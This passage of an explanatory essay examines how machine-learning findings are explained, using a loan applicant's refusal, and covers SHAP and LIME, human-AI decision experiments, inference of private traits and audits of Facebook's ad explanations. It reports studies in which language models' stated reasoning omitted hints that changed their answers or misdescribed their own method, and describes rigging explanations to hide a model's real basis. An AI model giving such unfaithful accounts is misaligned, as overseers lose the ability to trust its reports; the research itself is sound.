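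The theorem requires that the attribute can take many values, that the comparison group includes people outside the range of interest, and that the family of possible models includes functions with bends, as neural networks do. It doesn't apply if the reader knows the model is a weighted sum. For a score like SCHUFA's, which adds up points for separate criteria, shares of this kind would do no harm, though the points themselves are easier to read.

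The theorem concerns the worst model anyone could construct, which a bank's ordinarily trained model may not be. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard data sets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, chose 20 cases, and moved single attributes up and down by as much as a tenth of their range to see how each network's result changed. Then they checked whether they could predict these changes from the attributions. One task was to predict whether raising or lowering an attribute would increase the result, and another was to predict whether the result was sensitive to the attribute at all.

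SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the slope at the case did much better on some of the tables, but not on the images. This is fairly strong evidence against using SHAP to advise people like Marta. It isn't evidence that SHAP fails at its intended purpose of dividing a score, but people do read the shares as forecasts. The paper cites researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on how long patients survived.

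The proposed remedy is to decide what the question is and then run the model to answer it. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a 5 percent change in one attribute can move the result by more than 1 percentage point, and knows that the result never changes faster than the attribute. By the proposed formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect 92 percent of the time and never report one that isn't there. For ten attributes that vary together, the estimate is roughly 20,000 runs. The result of a boosted model changes in jumps, so the assumption about its rate of change fails, but the bank can read the cut-offs from the trees and test a value on each side.

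*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that shares for single attributes fail even on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated attributes, whereas Bilodeau's theorem requires models with some complexity. To avoid this failure, the paper proposes giving shares to groups of attributes. In Marta's case, the bank could report −10 for the missed payment, −5 for the new account and −25 for having both, which would reproduce the table exactly. But with 30 attributes there are 435 pairs, and someone would have to decide which to leave out.

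### Explanations that a lender can rig

If many models share the same attributions, a lender can look for one with attributions it likes. To keep the new account out of Marta's explanation, the lender in the example only has to change one row other than Marta's in the table.

| Applicant's record | Original score | Altered score | Result with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | Loan |
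| New account only | 45 | 80 | Loan |
| Missed payment only | 40 | 40 | Refusal |
| Both | 10 | 10 | Refusal |

The Shapley share of Marta's account is now ½ × [(80 − 50) + (10 − 40)] = 0, and the missed payment gets all 40 points. Yet the account still lowers her score by 30 points. The lender hasn't changed her score or its decision about any customer, so a customer would have no reason to suspect anything. An auditor with access to the model would discover the 30-point effect by removing the account from Marta's record and running the model again.

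*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and four co-authors, including Sameer Singh, who had helped to invent LIME, showed how a model's builders could hide the real basis of its decisions. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, which often look unlike those of real people. The researchers built a system that recognised the artificial records. It judged real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone, but used a harmless attribute for the artificial records. LIME's explanations then gave the harmless attribute as the main reason. SHAP could also be fooled, though less easily.

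Both tricks require intent, and a lender has easier ways to mislead people. It can choose the comparison group that puts the account first or last, or try several methods and publish the one it prefers. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, since the methods give different results even when everyone is honest. The calculations so far have put the loss from Marta's missed payment at 22.5, 26.7, 14.25 or 35 points, and each figure is correct for a slightly different question.

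### Reasons that hold with a stated probability

A sufficient reason, such as Marta's missed payment, guarantees the result, and anyone with access to the model can test it. For a larger model, such a reason may need too many conditions to be useful. In an example from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), it takes six facts to guarantee an approved applicant's result, including her citizenship and how long she has been employed. She could instead be given just two, her income and her low debts relative to it, and told that 2 percent of applicants who match her on both would have been refused.

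Their method produces a weighted sum, as LIME does, but the sum must exactly equal the model's result for the case being explained. They compared their method with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 public data sets, using ten cases from each and at most five terms per explanation. LIME's sum differed from the model's result in all 160 cases, as it did for Marta, whose fitted score was 16.3 or 12.8 instead of 10. The models' outputs ranged from −1 to +1. In seven of the 80 cases with a yes-or-no output, LIME was off by more than 1, which is half the distance between a yes and a no.

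Koriche and colleagues then looked at other records to which the explanation gave the same total as the original case, and measured how often the model's decision on them differed from its decision on that case. On the credit approval data, this error was 0.7 percent for their method and 4.3 percent for LIME. LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 data sets and tied on the other. Using more artificial records didn't help LIME, at least on the four data sets where they varied the number. Their method did better with 100 records than LIME did with 100,000. They designed both their method and the measure, and LIME was often slightly closer to the model on average over the whole neighbourhood. But a customer reads an explanation as a statement about her own case, so it seems reasonable to demand that it at least get that case right.

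The stated probability is more doubtful than the ranking. The program calculates it from invented neighbours, which it creates by flipping each yes/no fact independently, typically with a chance of about 27 percent. Because the researchers turned each amount into four yes/no brackets, an invented neighbour can belong to two income brackets at once. "Wrong in 2 percent of cases" therefore means 2 percent of these invented people, and the figure for the bank's real applicants could be quite different. A bank could calculate the real figure from its own files if enough past applicants match on the chosen facts.

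A weighted sum also can't display an interaction, as they point out themselves. They suggest adding terms for pairs of attributes in future work.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) apply the same idea to a whole model, which is closer to what an auditor needs. They look for a small set of attributes such that two random people who have the same values for all of them will very probably get the same decision. For example, income might be enough to explain one refusal but a poor guide to the model as a whole, if its effect depends on debts. Income and debts together might then predict the model's decision for nearly everyone.

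A simple way to find such a set is to add the most useful attribute, then the next most useful, and so on. This can fail when attributes matter only in combination. For example, if borrowers default when an odd number of warning signs applies to them, no single sign looks useful, so the search has no starting point. Koriche and Bounia instead measure the effects of combinations directly, by running the model on pairs of records that share some of their values. They prove that the set this finds is very probably almost as good as the best set of that size. In their tests on neural networks, their method found the best set more often than the simple search did, especially for larger sets. The proof assumes that attributes are independent of one another, which is not true of income and debts, for example. The method also needs many runs of the model, and about 64 times as many to detect combinations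 with half the effect.

At the end, the auditor knows which attributes largely determine the decisions, but she still has to find out how. Four attributes with five possible values each divide applicants into 625 groups, and she would need to know the usual decision for each group.

### Results that a language model writes up

A bank can also give the numbers to a language model and have it write Marta a letter. The letter will be easier to read than a table of Shapley shares, but it can't be more faithful than the numbers behind it. The model might easily write, "Without the missed payment, your score would have been 22.5 points higher." That would be false, because 22.5 is the missed payment's correctly calculated share, while her score would have been 35 points higher without it. A fluent explanation may mislead more than the number alone, since a reader who sees only "−22.5" might still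 ask what it means.

A program can check claims about what would have happened if Marta's record had been different. It can pick out each claim, make the change it describes to her record and run the lending model again. It can't check a sentence like "You appear to be relying on new credit to cover old debts" this way, because the lending model contains nothing about her motives. A cautious bank would keep such sentences out of its letters.

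The check becomes harder when the language model has made the judgement itself, for example by reading an applicant's file and recommending a refusal. The reasons it gives may not match what produced the recommendation. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

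Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The design of the test matters more, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a good reason. If adding a fact changes the answer and the stated reasons omit that fact, the reasons are incomplete. A bank could run the same test on loan files by changing a detail such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood, then comparing the recommendations and the reasons.

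In another 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, which is a valid method taught in school but not the one the network had used.

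When a language model writes a data analysis, errors can enter even earlier, while the data is being prepared. Suppose a manager asks a language model to analyse 100,000 loan files and report what predicts default. The program it writes may count customers with two loans twice, or treat loans that are still running as repaid. The report's numbers can then match the program's output, and its text can match the numbers, even though the conclusion is wrong. Rerunning the lending model won't reveal the error, because the error is in the data. Someone has to read the code, or test the whole process on artificial files with a known pattern and check whether that pattern appears in the report.

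## Experiments on decisions made with machine findings

An explanation can be short, faithful to the model and easy to read and still not improve decisions. A loan officer might ignore it, or find it so reassuring that she stops assessing the applicant herself. Researchers test this by giving people the same machine findings in different forms and comparing their decisions.

### Apartment prices with and without the workings

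Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four such experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data so they couldn't adjust them to the results.

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with a model's prediction to help them. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction. Only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model with two attributes and others one with eight. Within each group, half saw the model's weights and half saw only its predictions. A further group had no model at all. The two-attribute model was

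price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and the eight-attribute model kept these numbers and added six more weights.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

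People who saw the weights of the two-attribute model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result.

Knowing how the model worked didn't lead people to make better use of it. The researchers had expected participants to follow the predictions of the small, visible model more closely than those of the large, hidden one, but found no significant difference. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did much better than people without one, but would have done even better by copying its predictions.

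The last two apartments tested whether people could correct the model when it was badly wrong. The formula adds the same amount for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicts a price of $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if the apartment had one bathroom. People who saw the weights could see that the two superfluous bathrooms had added $700,000, yet they corrected this prediction less than people who didn't see the weights.

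The other apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-attribute model predicted $1,190,000. For this apartment, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one.

The later experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
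| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before hearing of the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

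weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $700,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weights again did not differ significantly between the small, visible model and the large, hidden one. It also didn't matter whether the researchers called the hidden model a model or a "human expert".

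Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors think the weights overloaded people with information, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. The results of the third and fourth experiments support this. People who first make their own estimate have to look at the apartment itself, and the warning pointed people to its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

A bank could easily copy the third experiment by asking loan officers for their own view before showing them the score. The warning is harder to copy because the researchers knew what the model had got wrong and named the two facts to compare in their message. They suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, but the lending model doesn't necessarily misjudge unusual applicants.

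The visible weights did help the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the formula that a bathroom was worth $350,000, and they note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. So a readable model can help an outsider who has time to examine it but can hinder someone who has to judge one case after another. An auditor may have good reason to demand a lending model's weights even if loan officers are better off not seeing them.

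### Data scientists and their charts

Most of those participants probably didn't work with models for a living. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who do. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they run into at work, then built those problems into a task using 1994 census records and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Eleven employees of a large technology company examined the data and the model. Five used charts of SHAP's shares, and six used InterpretML, whose model adds up a separate curve for each attribute.

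| Problem in the task | People who noticed it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| For a tenth of the high earners, the recorded age was replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| The same kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two attributes both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| The model was trained on 1994 data but was meant for the present | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

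The scoring was generous, since it counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw that an age of 38 raised the predicted income more than any other age and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The chart correctly showed that the model had learned to favour people aged 38. The fault was in the data, and the chart gave a good clue to it, but this participant took the clue as confirmation. A faithful explanation is of little use to an analyst who doesn't ask whether the pattern is plausible.

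Kaur and her co-authors then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half received charts with the attribute names rearranged, so that the least important attributes appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model. At most 5.6 percent could accurately say what the score on any of the charts measured, and roughly half didn't understand it at all.

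InterpretML's users answered more factual questions correctly than SHAP's users and found the task less demanding. People with more experience in machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model to use. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference when they observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution*. Curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts.

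*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) is more encouraging. Most of the ten practitioners it studied successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome is overall. The paper recommends good tutorials even for experienced users, but Kaur's participants also had a tutorial, so a tutorial alone isn't enough. The researchers had also built the tool themselves, and ten people are too few to show how often such tools mislead.

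### Patterns that came from chance

The bonus for 38-year-olds existed because the researchers had altered the records. A chart of unaltered records can mislead in the same way, because some patterns in any sample arise by chance.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people mistake such accidents for real patterns. They gave 28 students, all with some training in statistics, invented records about either the customers of a shopping website or people's sleep. The students had up to 15 minutes to explore the records in bar charts and similar displays and write down any reliable observations. Because the researchers had generated the records, they knew which attributes were really related.

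On average, more than 60 percent of a student's findings were false, and almost all the errors were of one kind. The students reported 155 findings in total, and the study's averages imply the following breakdown.

| Finding | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

All 91 false patterns were readable. "Older customers spend more" is equally easy to understand whether it is true or arose by chance in the sample, so a manager can't judge whether a finding is true by how clear it is.

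Part of the reason is the number of charts people look at. The researchers replayed each session with the student, using eye-tracking data, and counted another 620 comparisons across all students that they had made but not reported. Together with the reported findings, that is about 28 comparisons per person. If none of them reflects a real pattern, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking convincing by accident, the chance that at least one will look convincing is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or 76 percent.

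The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence for each pattern when there are more comparisons. If only one of ten comparisons looks striking, for example, the probability of a pattern that strong arising by chance has to be 0.5 percent or less, instead of the usual 5 percent.

When the researchers applied this procedure to the reported findings alone, using the same data, about 11 percent of the patterns that passed were false. The share fell to about 5 or 6 percent when they tested the findings on fresh data or included the unreported comparisons in the correction. A bank often has fresh data, since new loans keep ending, but it is much less likely to have a record of every chart an analyst has looked at. A language model that analyses data by writing programs can leave such a record, but the correction matters even more because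 the model can run thousands of comparisons in an afternoon.

The figure of 60 percent shouldn't be applied to companies in general, because their records may contain a larger share of real relationships than the invented data did, and then a smaller share of the claimed ones would be false. The invented data had twelve attributes, and six of the 66 possible pairs were really related. Someone who picked pairs at random would have been right 9 percent of the time, and the students did better than that.

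### When a person and a machine decide together

The balance between person and machine may differ for tasks that don't involve apartment prices. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well the two performed together.

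To make different tasks comparable, the analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with the system outperforms about 74 percent of people without it. But people with an AI system did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system (g = −0.23).

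The result depended heavily on which of the two was better.

| Better performer when working alone | Combination compared with that performer (g) |
|---|---|
| Person | +0.46 |
| AI system | −0.54 |

One set of experiments in the analysis shows this especially well because it used the same screen layout and participant pool, and equally accurate AI systems, for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
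|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI system made per hundred pictures. With the reviews, they overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, while people who are worse than the machine don't know when to overrule it.

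A small calculation shows why this gets harder as machines improve. Let p be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. Then

accuracy together = p − p × s + (1 − p) × c

Suppose a lending model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a loan officer corrects five of its ten mistakes. If she also overturns more than five of the 90 correct results, the bank would have done better without her. If the model is right in 98 cases and she again corrects half its mistakes, she fixes only one, so the bank is worse off if she overturns more than one of the 98 correct results.

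People make two kinds of error with machine findings. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong finding without looking further, and under-reliance is disregarding a correct one. Participants in the apartment experiments made both errors. They strayed from the model's good predictions for ordinary apartments and stayed too close to its bad predictions for unusual ones. Telling them to trust the model more would have helped with the ordinary apartments but hurt with the unusual ones.

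When a person and a machine together do worse than the machine alone, over-reliance can't be the only cause, because someone who accepts everything does exactly as well as the machine. When the machine is the better of the two, the loss must come from people overruling it in the wrong cases. A bank that worries only about loan officers who accept every score may therefore miss the errors made by officers who overrule correct ones.

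Comparing the combination of person and machine with the better of the two is also a hard test, because the analysis picks the better one after the results are known, while a bank has to choose beforehand. When person and machine are about equally good, the higher score in an experiment will sometimes be due to luck, which makes the combination look a little worse than it is. This can't explain the gains in experiments where people were better, since it should have made those gains look smaller.

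Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and neither did telling people how confident the AI system was. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that researchers study how to divide the work between person and machine instead. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the machine gave its answer and a person then made the final decision about the same case. Only three experiments assigned person and machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three are too few to conclude much. A lender could try this by leaving ordinary applications to the model and giving loan officers those about which they have information the model lacks, such as that the applicant has just changed jobs.

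### Language-model assistants and people with a stake

The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Almost all the experiments were different. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. They found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons.

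People did better with generative AI than alone (g = 0.53). People working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by a g of 0.35, but this figure comes from only 171 comparisons because few of the experiments also tested the AI system alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI agent from a different model family check more. They acknowledge that the checks were small and that different models can make the same mistakes.

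Explanations look better in the newer analysis, where people gained more over working alone in experiments in which the AI system gave an explanation. That isn't necessarily because they understood more. If the system is better than the person, anything that persuades the person to follow it will improve the result, including a fluent but wrong account of how the system reached its answer. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat such differences as ideas for further tests. Dividing the work between the person and the system was also associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone.

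These averages are at best a rough guide for a bank that gives its loan officers a language-model assistant, because they combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the individual results vary widely. They also don't measure what happens to people's skills after years with an assistant. A loan officer who can no longer assess an application alone would be worse at noticing when the assistant is wrong.

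The participants also had less at stake than a loan officer, who may have to defend a bad loan to a superior a year later, or Marta, who has to live with the refusal. The people pricing apartments received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, whatever they estimated. Kaur's participants had the right profession, but they received a $20 voucher or gift card and weren't responsible for the model afterwards.

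In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online piecework sites gained less from AI than other participants did. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. If the newer result holds, experiments with these recruits underestimate how much professionals gain. But this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of professional skill from the effect of having a personal stake.

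*Odds and insights*, a later online study of the false patterns that people see in charts, gave participants a stake in their decisions through incentives designed to reward caution. It also tested several ways of showing how uncertain the data were. Some of these displays improved participants' decisions and led to fewer false discoveries than using no correction for the number of comparisons. But participants still controlled false discoveries less well than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which a computer can run in a fraction of a second.

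## What systems in use infer about people, and what people are shown

Participants in these experiments always saw the machine's finding, but Marta often sees only its effects, such as a refusal or an advertisement, and may not know that a finding exists. She can't try to understand it until a company shows it to her, and what the company can show depends on the form in which it holds the finding.

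### Traits predicted from Facebook likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how much a very simple record reveals about people: the Facebook pages they have liked, such as those for bands, brands and jokes. The study used the likes of 58,466 American volunteers, along with their profiles and, for some, the results of personality tests and surveys.

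The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 likes, then compressed each row into 100 numbers that kept as much of the table's information as possible. They used 30 numbers for a few traits with less data. They predicted yes-or-no traits from these numbers with logistic regression, which they tested on volunteers left out of the fitting.

| Groups to tell apart | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of the larger group |
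|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% | 84% |
| Male or female | 93% | 62% |
| Gay or straight men | 88% | 96% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% | 65% (liberals) |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% | 90% |
| Parents together until the person was 21, or not | 60% | 56% |

The middle column is easy to misread. Its 88 percent figure means that the model gives the gay man the higher score in 88 percent of randomly chosen pairs of one gay man and one straight man. Companies don't see people in such pairs. Only 4.3 percent of the men had profiles stating an interest only in men, so a program that called every man straight would have been right about 96 percent of the time.

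A score of this quality typically allows a cut-off that gets about 80 percent of each group right. Among 1,000 men, that cut-off would flag 34 of the 43 gay men and 191 of the 957 straight men, so about 85 percent of the flagged men would be straight. This may still be good enough for an advertiser, since gay men are more than three times as common among the flagged men as among all men. But for someone who lives where homosexuality is dangerous, a wrong flag can do as much harm as a right one. Kosinski and his co-authors warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's freedom or life.

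The scores predicted from likes for the personality trait openness to experience had a correlation of 0.43 with questionnaire scores. When people took the questionnaire twice, their two scores had a correlation of 0.50, so the likes did nearly as well as the test. This result also needs care, because the questionnaire had only 20 questions for five traits, and 0.50 is low for a test that is supposed to measure something stable. For most of the other traits, the likes did about half as well as the test.

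Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak signs such as a like for Britney Spears. A like for curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

Marta could still have had a complete explanation of such a prediction. Every step before the final percentage is a weighted sum, so the researchers could have converted the weights on the 100 numbers back into one weight for each like. Half the volunteers had 68 likes or fewer, and a list of 68 weights is short enough to add up. She would then know exactly how much liking curly fries had counted, but not why, which makes the model nonintuitive but not inscrutable in Selbst and Barocas's terms.

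### Attributes inferred from ordinary writing

Language models can infer personal details from what people write and give reasons that are easy to follow. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking for eight attributes such as age, income and place of residence. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne and explained that drivers there make this unusual turn.

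The network that produced this answer is far too large for anyone to follow, and the stated reason may not describe how it reached the answer. But the reason is good evidence whether or not the network used it, and Marta could check it in a minute, which she couldn't do with the curly fries.

GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the attributes, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 percent. It did best on sex (98 percent) and worst on income (63 percent), for which there were only 40 cases. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves. They estimate that the models did this kind of work 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost.

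These percentages measure agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers had no record of the users' real ages or incomes. They inferred the attributes from the comments, with help from search engines and the names of the forums, which the models didn't get. They kept only the attributes they were at least "quite certain" of, which left 1,066 for 520 people, or about two of the eight per person. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal such things. So GPT-4 could find most of what a patient reader could find, but it might not have been able to infer all eight attributes for a typical user.

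Removing obvious personal details only partly prevented these inferences. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, dates, ages and names, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the attributes easiest to spot, but by only 8 for the hardest. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes another tool, Rescriber, which finds personal information in a message to a chatbot and suggests a placeholder or vaguer wording. Such a tool can easily replace "Melbourne", but it would also have to recognise that "hook turn" reveals the city.

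In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both newer than GPT-4, inferred personal attributes from 100 invented conversations better than human readers did. On 50 further questions that required using such attributes, the two models scored 82 and 76 percent, and people scored 69 percent. Tests on real people's writing are stronger evidence, because invented conversations may contain clearer hints than real ones.

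In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the people behind pseudonyms from their real writing. A language model picks out details in someone's posts that could identify them, a search through embeddings finds similar profiles elsewhere, and the model then compares the best candidates and rejects weak matches. With internet access, the researchers' agent identified users of the Hacker News forum with high precision, meaning that most of the names it gave were right. Precision doesn't measure how many of the users it found.

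Naming the author of a single text is harder, and success depends heavily on who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), two of the strongest current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon, rated how familiar they were with each writer. They then named the author of about 58 to 61 percent of texts by the most familiar writers, but only 1 to 4 percent of texts by unfamiliar ones. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's familiarity rating predicted which accounts it could identify better than the amount they had posted did. Marta probably couldn't be named this way, but a company can guess her age without knowing her name.

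Current models can also get such guesses badly wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could match answers about happiness to their writers' ages, and found severe errors and misplaced confidence. The test used only three texts and had no human readers for comparison, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But Marta has most reason to see the inferences that are wrong.

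### A label in a list and an inference on demand

Suppose an advertising company has worked out that Marta is probably a parent. If it stores this as a label in its database, it can print, correct or delete the label, and Marta has a specific claim to dispute if she disagrees.

A company that keeps Marta's messages and has a language model doesn't need the label, because it can ask the model whenever the question comes up. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) includes instructions for predicting how someone voted in India's 2024 election from their Google searches. The instructions are only a few lines long and call for two or three sentences of reasoning followed by the answer. Whoever writes them could quickly switch to inferring religion or health instead. There is no complete list of what the company can infer about Marta, because it would have to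 cover every question anyone might ask.

An embedding is somewhere in between. Kosinski and colleagues computed 100 numbers for each volunteer, which worked much like an embedding. None of the numbers stood for politics, but 9,752 volunteers had stated their political views, so the researchers could fit weights to predict anyone's politics from their numbers. Without those volunteers, nobody could have inferred politics from the numbers. Whether someone can infer Marta's politics from her embedding therefore depends partly on what other people have disclosed.

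| What the company holds | What it can show Marta | What remains if it deletes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| A stored label | The label | The records it came from |
| An embedding | Unnamed numbers, or attributes that someone has fitted weights for | The numbers |
| Her messages and a language model | The messages, and past answers if it kept them | The messages and the model |

A system can also treat Marta according to a trait without anyone asking about it. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) points out that people's writing contains signs of the groups they belong to, and that a chatbot receives these signs whenever a conversation goes beyond the first message. Earlier research it cites found that such signs affect a model's answers and even the marks it gives to essays. In that case, there is neither a label for Marta nor a past answer to a question about her.

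### Audits of Facebook's explanations

Facebook was the first social network to explain its advertising to users. A button next to each ad led to a short explanation, and a preferences page listed attributes advertisers could use to reach the user. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked both with 35 users, whose browsers recorded 26,173 ads and their explanations.

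Outsiders usually can't tell whether such an explanation is right, because they don't know what the advertiser asked for. The researchers could check because they bought ads themselves and targeted them at the 35 users. In 79 of their experiments they specified two or three attributes, but the explanations never gave more than one.

When the attributes were of the same type, the explanation gave the most common one. If the researchers aimed an ad at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation mentioned only video games. The rarer attribute would usually have told the user more. An advertiser could keep a sensitive attribute out of the explanation by adding one that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a phone.

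Some explanations were misleading as well as incomplete. In 65 experiments the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the user's area.

The preferences page listed 247 attributes per user on average, and about 4 percent of them changed from one day to the next. For 97 percent of the interests, the reason given was vague, such as that the user had liked a related page, with no indication of which one. The researchers found 205 attributes that appeared in ad explanations but never on the preferences page. Some may have been listed there for less than a day, since the researchers checked only once a day.

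The page never showed attributes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell records about consumers. These attributes made up 507 of the 1,121 that American advertisers could choose from, and included estimates of people's savings. At most, a user could learn that an ad was "based on data provided by Acxiom", one of the largest brokers. Facebook said it left these attributes out because it hadn't collected the data itself.

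Acxiom's attributes covered about 152 million American users, but that figure doesn't measure their accuracy. Users couldn't see the estimates of their own savings, though they were best placed to notice if these were wrong.

Advertisers have since handed over much of the choice of audience to Facebook's owner, Meta. With a tool called Advantage+, they no longer have to specify interests or demographics, because Meta's system finds suitable people using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 ads from 201 users to see how informative Facebook's ad explanations still were. For 67 percent of the ads for local services, such as a house for sale in a particular town, the explanation contained only general facts, for example that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States.

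Castleman and Korolova couldn't see the advertisers' settings, so they have only indirect evidence that Advantage+ was the reason. But an explanation of this kind could be accurate about the advertiser's choices and still explain almost nothing about why someone saw an ad. Andreou and colleagues had separated the advertiser's choice of an audience from Facebook's later choice of an ad for each person, and the explanations they studied covered only the advertiser's choice. Such explanations cover less as Meta's system makes more of the decisions.

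The newer audit also tested a button described as a way to see less of a topic. Some participants pressed it for either parenting or weight control, and the others didn't. The table gives the share of participants' ads that were about the topic.

| Topic | Pressed the button? | Before | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | No | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Parenting | Yes | 16.3% | 13.9% |
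| Weight control | No | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| Weight control | Yes | 3.8% | 11.4% |

The overall rise in ads about weight control was to be expected, because the researchers had asked people who saw no such ads to visit the websites of companies like WeightWatchers. For both topics, people who pressed the button fared better than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 74 people pressed the button, and each person saw only seven or eight ads each time, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the button doesn't seem to stop such ads reliably.

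Among people who pressed it for parenting, the share fell from 18.7 to 4.1 percent, except among women aged 25 to 45, for whom the share rose from 15.5 to 18.3 percent. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak after correcting for the number of tests, but we would expect such a difference if the system stopped using the interest label and still relied on other signs that a woman was likely to have children.

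### What people know about their profiles

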